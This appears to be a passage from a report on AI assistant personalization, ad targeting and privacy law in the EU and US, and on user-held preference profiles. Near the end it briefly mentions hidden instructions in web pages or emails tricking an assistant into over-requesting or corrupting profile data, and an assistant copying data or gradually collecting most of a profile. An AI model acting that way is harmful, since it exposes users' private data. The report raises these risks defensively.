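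Elsewhere, the new terms went beyond ads. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's revised privacy policy also lets Meta use the conversations to develop its AI, and that the policy covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user. Ruth's brother could add to her profile by asking Meta AI about their father.

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries in August 2026 (Kitson (2026), *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*). However, personalized ads were "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by PPC Land. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, gives a separate legal basis for each use of data.

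| Use | Data | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Past chats, responses to earlier ads, information from advertisers | Consent |
| Generic ads | The current chat, location, time of day, type of device | Legitimate interests |
| Reports to advertisers | Ad views and clicks | Legitimate interests |
| Training models on chats | What users type or upload, if they leave training on | Legitimate interests |

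Consent means that OpenAI has to ask first and the user can change her mind later. A company that relies on legitimate interests can go ahead without asking if its reasons outweigh the user's interests and rights, although she can object.

OpenAI's position on consent for ads in the EU seems to have loosened over the summer. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported in June that OpenAI would show ads in the EU only to people who had opted in, and would rely on consent instead of legitimate interests. By late August, it required consent only for personalizing ads. People who decline personalization still see ads based on their current chat, unless they pay for a higher plan or choose a free version with no ads and lower limits. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out that these legal bases are OpenAI's own view, which no regulator or court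 had endorsed.

In Europe, the policy requires consent for using information from advertisers to choose more relevant ads, so a shop that uploads Ruth's email address shouldn't be able to target her if she has refused. OpenAI's general help pages leave this question open.

### What European law requires

Besides data minimization, the GDPR requires purpose limitation, which means a company must state why it is collecting data and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. If Ruth describes her evenings with her father to get advice, using those descriptions to choose ads is a different purpose, and OpenAI has to justify it separately.

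Both principles are weaker when the purpose is broad. A provider that says it wants to personalize answers can argue that almost anything in a chat might be useful one day. Regulators can reply that Liu and colleagues found too many records make answers worse, but a provider could still defend keeping a long history to search.

Health data gets extra protection, and a company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use it. This gives OpenAI a legal reason, as well as a reputational one, to keep ads out of conversations about illness.

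The GDPR formally covers all five steps at which data can move, but in these two cases it mainly changed the last, the reuse of data for ads. Meta AI still receives Europeans' messages, and ChatGPT still stores their chats and can train on them unless they opt out.

Critics of such laws argue that they deprive people of useful services. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, presents personalization as giving consumers more power and describes worries about it as a recurring "panic". OpenAI's European terms suggest that the law can separate personalized ads from personalized answers. OpenAI bases personalized answers on its contract with the user or on legitimate interests, rather than on consent. Ruth could therefore refuse personalized ads in Europe and still get advice that takes her father into account.

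### The dispute over "consent or pay"

A company that must ask for consent can still charge people who refuse. In November 2023 Meta gave Europeans a choice between paying for Facebook and Instagram without ads and consenting to personalized ads.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) at the request of the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities. The Board concluded that large platforms would in most cases not get valid consent if they let users choose only between consenting and paying a fee. It said they should consider offering a free version with less intrusive ads. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, the fee also mustn't be so high that it pushes people into consenting, and refusing consent shouldn't shut them out of the service.

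The European Commission reached a similar result under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to very large platforms it has designated as gatekeepers. In April 2025 it found Meta in breach and fined the company €200 million (Digital Policy Alert). The decision covers only March to November 2024, after which Meta added a free option with less personalized ads (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*).

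In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged Meta's promise to offer users a proper choice between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less for more limited personalization. Meta introduced the new screens in January 2026 and, according to heise online's *DMA*, kept the paid version too. But adding an option doesn't help much if people can't find it. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organization, complains that Meta showed the new option late in the process and described it in unclear, loaded language. Meta (2026) still describes a "fundamental disagreement" with the Commission.

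Meta introduced the revised choice a little over two years after its original offer. The fine was less than 0.2% of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, and would hardly have changed the company's calculations by itself. BEUC thinks the threat of repeated penalties led Meta to make changes after the decision, and calls those changes minor.

In October 2025, the European Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines that would require gatekeepers to get separate consent before combining data from different services, including for AI training (Digital Watch's *Public consultation*). Meta, for example, would need a user's consent to combine her AI chats with her Instagram activity. The EDPB's chair was still calling the guidelines a draft in May 2026 (Talus, 2026).

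The other is the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the version that EU governments agreed to on 21 October. Websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure contextual ads. This would favour contextual ads over personalized ones, because only personalized ads would still need a consent screen. If a user refused consent, websites would have to wait four months before asking again.

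The governments' version also adopts a relative definition of personal data, in which a record is personal only for a company that can identify the person. That could weaken protection for chat logs without names, since people who know Ruth may recognize her from her story even if the company holding the log can't identify her. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament hasn't settled its own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments.

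### American law starts from the opposite default

In the United States, companies can generally track people until they object. Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU* found in OpenAI's code that the company had updated its pixel before the European launch so that advertisers could ask visitors for permission and tracking would stop if a visitor withdrew it. American law didn't require either feature.

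The United States still has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If OpenAI gave advertisers Ruth's chats after promising not to, the FTC could treat that as deception, but that claim would depend on OpenAI having made the promise.

State laws fill some of the gap. California lets residents opt out of the sale of their data, and of its sharing for ads based on their activity across different businesses. Other states grant similar rights. These laws mostly cover data that moves between companies, so they have less effect on a provider that uses its own chats to choose ads in its own app. Maryland goes further, limiting collection to what is reasonably necessary for the product a person requests. That is closer to European minimization, and could apply to the first step as well as the fifth.

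### Paying with money or with lower limits

ChatGPT users who dislike ads can pay for Plus or accept lower limits on the free plan, but the price of Plus is a poor measure of what privacy costs. Plus launched in 2023 at $20 a month, or $240 a year, while the private design in the earlier break-even example cost the company $5 per user a year. Most of the difference pays for more use and better models. Someone who only wants to keep her chats out of advertising has to buy those too, so the number of Plus subscribers doesn't measure how many people would pay for privacy alone.

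Experiments can isolate how much money people will give up for privacy, but the results depend heavily on how researchers present the choice. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers in a mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their name, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, turning down an extra $2. Only about one in ten of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

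Both groups faced the same final choice, so neither figure is the true value of privacy. People tended to keep what they already had. This favours companies that collect data by default and sell privacy as an upgrade, and it suggests that far more people would keep a private default than would pay to leave a public one. Gift card purchases also reveal much less than a year of conversations with an AI, which shoppers might have wanted more than $2 to expose.

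The usual objection to selling privacy is that poorer people will have less of it. If Ruth cut her working hours to look after her father, she would be less able to pay for privacy just when she had more to hide from advertisers. The EDPB warns against making data protection something people have to pay for. OpenAI counters that ads make powerful AI available to everyone, including people who can't pay. Contextual ads partly reconcile these positions because they raise money from free users without using their history. The free version without ads also helps, but OpenAI's European policy doesn't specify its limits, and tight limits could push people towards ads just as a high fee does.

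A subscription changes only the advertising part of the fifth step. OpenAI's policy limits ad-related uses of data to the Free and Go plans, but it doesn't limit training to those plans. A Plus subscriber who wants to keep her chats out of the fourth step has to switch training off, as a free user does. The provider still stores a subscriber's profile, and a court could demand it.

Subscriptions may even strengthen one motive to collect data, which is to keep the customer. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that the more an assistant remembers, the more its user loses by leaving, because she would have to explain herself again to a new one. This is a theoretical claim that the paper doesn't measure. But a company that earns $240 a year from Ruth has an obvious reason to make its assistant's memory of her useful and hard to move.

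### A profile that Ruth lends to assistants

If the profile belonged to Ruth and worked with any assistant, she could leave without starting again. Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, propose a standard for this, the Human Context Protocol, and have built a working prototype. It stores preferences in ordinary language on a server that the user controls. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes three operations that the server offers to an assistant: finding out what kinds of preferences it holds, searching them and updating them. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March, adds a design for permissions and record keeping. Put together, they would work like this:

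1. Ruth stores short statements, such as "I want to be home in the evenings". Each has a date, a category and a label showing whether she wrote it or a model inferred it.
2. She connects an assistant and lets it read some categories, perhaps work and family, for a limited time.
3. When she asks about the job, the assistant checks what kinds of preferences exist and searches for relevant ones.
4. The server checks the permission and returns only the entries that the task needs. The assistant might learn that Ruth puts family before pay, but not her father's diagnosis.
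5. The assistant answers. If Ruth mentions a new priority, it can send an update for her to inspect and correct.
6. The server logs every access, and Ruth can withdraw the permission.

This moves storage, the second step, away from the provider and reduces what the provider sees at the third. It could also change the first step, because Ruth can state her values instead of letting a company infer them from her chats. However, the server needs its own model to make the selection in step 4. Stanford HAI notes that most memory systems now send this work to hosted models, which would expose the whole profile to another company. A small model on Ruth's phone could make the selection instead.

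Written statements may also describe people less accurately than their choices do. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, answers based on people's own instructions did worse than answers based on five choices. A user-held profile could also store choices or value scores, but different assistants would then need a shared definition of the scores.

Today's assistants offer a cruder option, in which users ask one assistant to write out what it has stored about them and paste the text into another. Anthropic's Claude has an import feature for this. This creates a second copy of the profile without limiting how the new provider uses it or changing what the old one keeps. The copy may also be incomplete, as ChatGPT's own memory summary can be. Stanford HAI describes current memory features as incompatible with one another.

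European law gives people a right to take their data to another provider, which OpenAI's policy acknowledges. But regulators interpret that right as covering only what a person supplied, not what the company inferred from it. The provider could therefore keep its conclusions about a user's values even if she moved her chats elsewhere.

### Copying, upkeep and theft

An assistant can keep a copy of any part of a profile it reads. Ruth's log would show what the server sent but not what the recipient did with it, and withdrawing permission doesn't erase the copy. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) accept in *Protocols and Power* that such open connections require users to trust developers with whatever they share. An assistant could also ask for a little more with each request until it had most of the profile. Trusted hardware that deletes the data after each answer would help, as would a legal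 duty to delete it. Without one of these, a user-held profile does little about the fifth step.

Burke (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, treats whether users can move their profiles to a new recommender as a separate policy choice from whether the old one keeps a copy to learn from. Ending the old recommender's access protects privacy better, but it affects the fourth step, since the people who stay get recommendations from a system with less data. In a later simulation, *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026), the effects varied widely between datasets and algorithms. Suppliers of niche items sometimes did best when users owned their profiles, and sometimes when the profiles stayed with the old service or disappeared.

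Earlier attempts at user-held profiles have failed because they took too much work to maintain. Solid, a project that lets people store their data in personal "pods" and grant apps access, has struggled because running a pod is awkward and few services support it. Stanford HAI concludes that a system fails if people have to keep entering information deliberately, and that entries go out of date unless something updates them. Language models make entering and updating information easier, since Ruth can say "my father has moved into a care home" and the model can find the entries to change. She would still have to decide who may read what. Most people would probably accept whatever permissions an assistant requested, so the default settings would matter more than the controls.

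The remaining worry is security. A single file describing a person's values, health, money and family is more useful to a thief than the same facts scattered among ten companies, and Ruth can't change her values after a leak as she would change a password. The risk depends on where the file is kept. An intruder who breaks into a provider may get millions of profiles, whereas profiles on phones have to be stolen one at a time. That advantage disappears if most people let the same company host their profiles. Hidden instructions in a web page or email could also trick an assistant into requesting entries it doesn't need or saving false ones.

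A standard also works only if companies adopt it, and Stanford HAI observes that the companies best placed to build detailed profiles gain most from keeping them locked in. Each would like to import its rivals' memories without making its own easy to export. Newcomers have more reason to support a common format, since it would let them serve Ruth well on her first day. Moure and colleagues regard the incentive to lock profiles in as the main obstacle. They suggest that if independent memory services don't catch on, regulators could treat forcing customers to use a company's own memory system as illegal tying, which means making people take one product to get another.
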